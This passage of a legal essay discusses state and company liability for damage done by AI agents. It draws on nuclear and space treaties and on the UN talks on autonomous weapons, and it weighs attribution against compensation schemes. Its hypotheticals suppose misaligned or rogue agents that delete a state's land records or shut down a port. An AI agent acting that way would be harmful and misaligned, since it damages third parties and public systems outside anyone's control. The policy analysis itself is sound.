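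Nuclear law provides an example of channelling. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear damage, the operator of a power plant is liable without proof of fault and must carry insurance or other security. If that proves inadequate, the state where the plant stands must make up the shortfall, up to the limit of the operator's liability. The state accepted this duty by treaty, and the duty does not depend on treating the accident as the state's act. In 2006 the International Law Commission recommended a similar arrangement for hazardous activities in general, with operators liable first and states ensuring that extra money is available. The Commission's principles are not binding and are aimed at physical harm.

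Applied to AI, such a scheme would cover damage caused by a private developer's misaligned agent even if both the developer and its government had been careful. Suppose a treaty required developers to insure against damage abroad up to $2 billion and made their home states guarantee payment up to that sum. If a company's agent then caused $1.5 billion of damage in Kenya and the insurer paid only $900 million, the home state would have to ensure that the victims received the remaining $600 million. Victims would bear any damage above $2 billion unless the treaty added a shared fund.

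Tran does not recommend a particular scheme and doubts that rival states would easily agree on one. Insurers can price a risk when they can identify the victims and count the losses, but catastrophic AI accidents may exceed what private insurers can cover. Tran also asks why taxpayers should underwrite private AI, since the public benefit of vaccines is clearer than that of an agent that researches shipping prices. The best reply is that somebody will bear the loss anyway, and the developer's home state, unlike the victims' state, has at least taxed the company and had the chance to regulate it.

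Several recent proposals address only the liability of companies. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, although experts think American law may not cover rogue agents. Better company liability would help foreign victims if they could sue in American courts and the company could pay, but it would not make the United States itself answer for the harm.

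### What the UN weapons talks have agreed

Governments have discussed responsibility for autonomous systems mainly in talks on weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works on lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2022 the group agreed that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including those potentially involving such weapons, "entails international responsibility of that State", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That statement applies Article 1 of the Articles to a new kind of weapon but does not cover how to attribute the weapon's conduct.

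By December 2025 the group had a longer draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It provided that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This fits Gaeta's view because it ties responsibility to human decisions. The draft would also have required states to take all appropriate steps against violations involving these weapons, whether by people under their jurisdiction or on territory under their jurisdiction. That clause could cover a private arms company, but the state's own duty would be to prevent violations. The version under discussion in March kept the sentence about machines, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Statement on Box V* (2026).

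The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting later that month that the agreed elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained there that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The December draft is therefore an unreliable guide to the final wording. Just before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements do not create new legal obligations or expand existing ones, according to another United Nations transcript.

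In November the review conference agreed to open a path towards an international agreement. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding one, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the watered-down outcome left open whether future measures would be binding. After more than a decade of talks, governments have confirmed that the existing law of state responsibility covers autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed on a new attribution rule. The talks do not cover a company's research agent in peacetime.

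### Would states consent?

The most practical objection to all these proposals is that the states with the most advanced AI would have the most to pay, and these states have resisted much weaker commitments. At the weapons talks in March 2026, Russia and the United States argued that existing law was sufficient for autonomous weapons, ThePrint reported. Governments that reject binding rules for their own weapons are unlikely to guarantee the conduct of their software companies.

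The space powers accepted strict liability, so self-interest does not always stop states from doing so. An American government might want a guarantee from China if a Chinese company's agent had just shut down an American port. A treaty could also cap the payments and exclude small intrusions, but a global one seems unlikely before a serious accident. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that middle powers could open their markets only to AI agents that meet agreed standards. The Australian and Japanese governments could similarly buy only from foreign developers that can show they are insured for damage. That would secure some compensation without American consent, though it would not make the United States responsible.

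### Countermeasures over accidents

Strict attribution could also make disputes more dangerous. Suppose an AI treaty copied Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, and an American company's agent accidentally deleted Brazil's land records. If the deletion counted as an act of the United States and breached Brazil's sovereignty, Brazil could eventually suspend a trade obligation towards the United States over an accident that nobody in the US government had known about. With thousands of agents at work, such disputes could become common.

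This argument is much stronger against strict attribution than against strict liability. Under the Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage its falling satellite causes, even if nobody has broken the law. Countermeasures respond to wrongful acts, so the victim's state could take them only if the launching state wrongfully refused to pay. Under a similar AI treaty, Brazil would get compensation and the United States could easily end the dispute by paying. A payment guarantee therefore looks more workable than a rule that attributes every company's accident to a state. The drawback is that Brazil would get money without a finding that anyone had violated its rights.

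### Letting people off

Boutin's worry about treating AI systems as agents also applies to some of these proposals. If the law treats the machine as the actor, a commander or an engineer may find it easier to avoid blame. Article 58 of the Articles partly addresses this by preserving any individual responsibility under international law of people who act for a state. A state that has to pay also has a reason to find out which official or company was careless and recover the money.

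Compensation schemes carry the same risk, though less obviously. Nuclear law channels claims to the plant's operator, so victims generally cannot sue the firm that supplied a defective reactor. If an AI treaty channelled claims to whoever deployed an agent, a developer whose training had made the agent misaligned might pay nothing. A hospital that bought a scheduling agent would have to insure against a flaw it could not see or fix. Directing claims to the developer would put the cost on the company best able to prevent the flaw. But that would be unfair if the hospital had switched off the safeguards, so the treaty would need to let the developer recover compensation from a careless customer.
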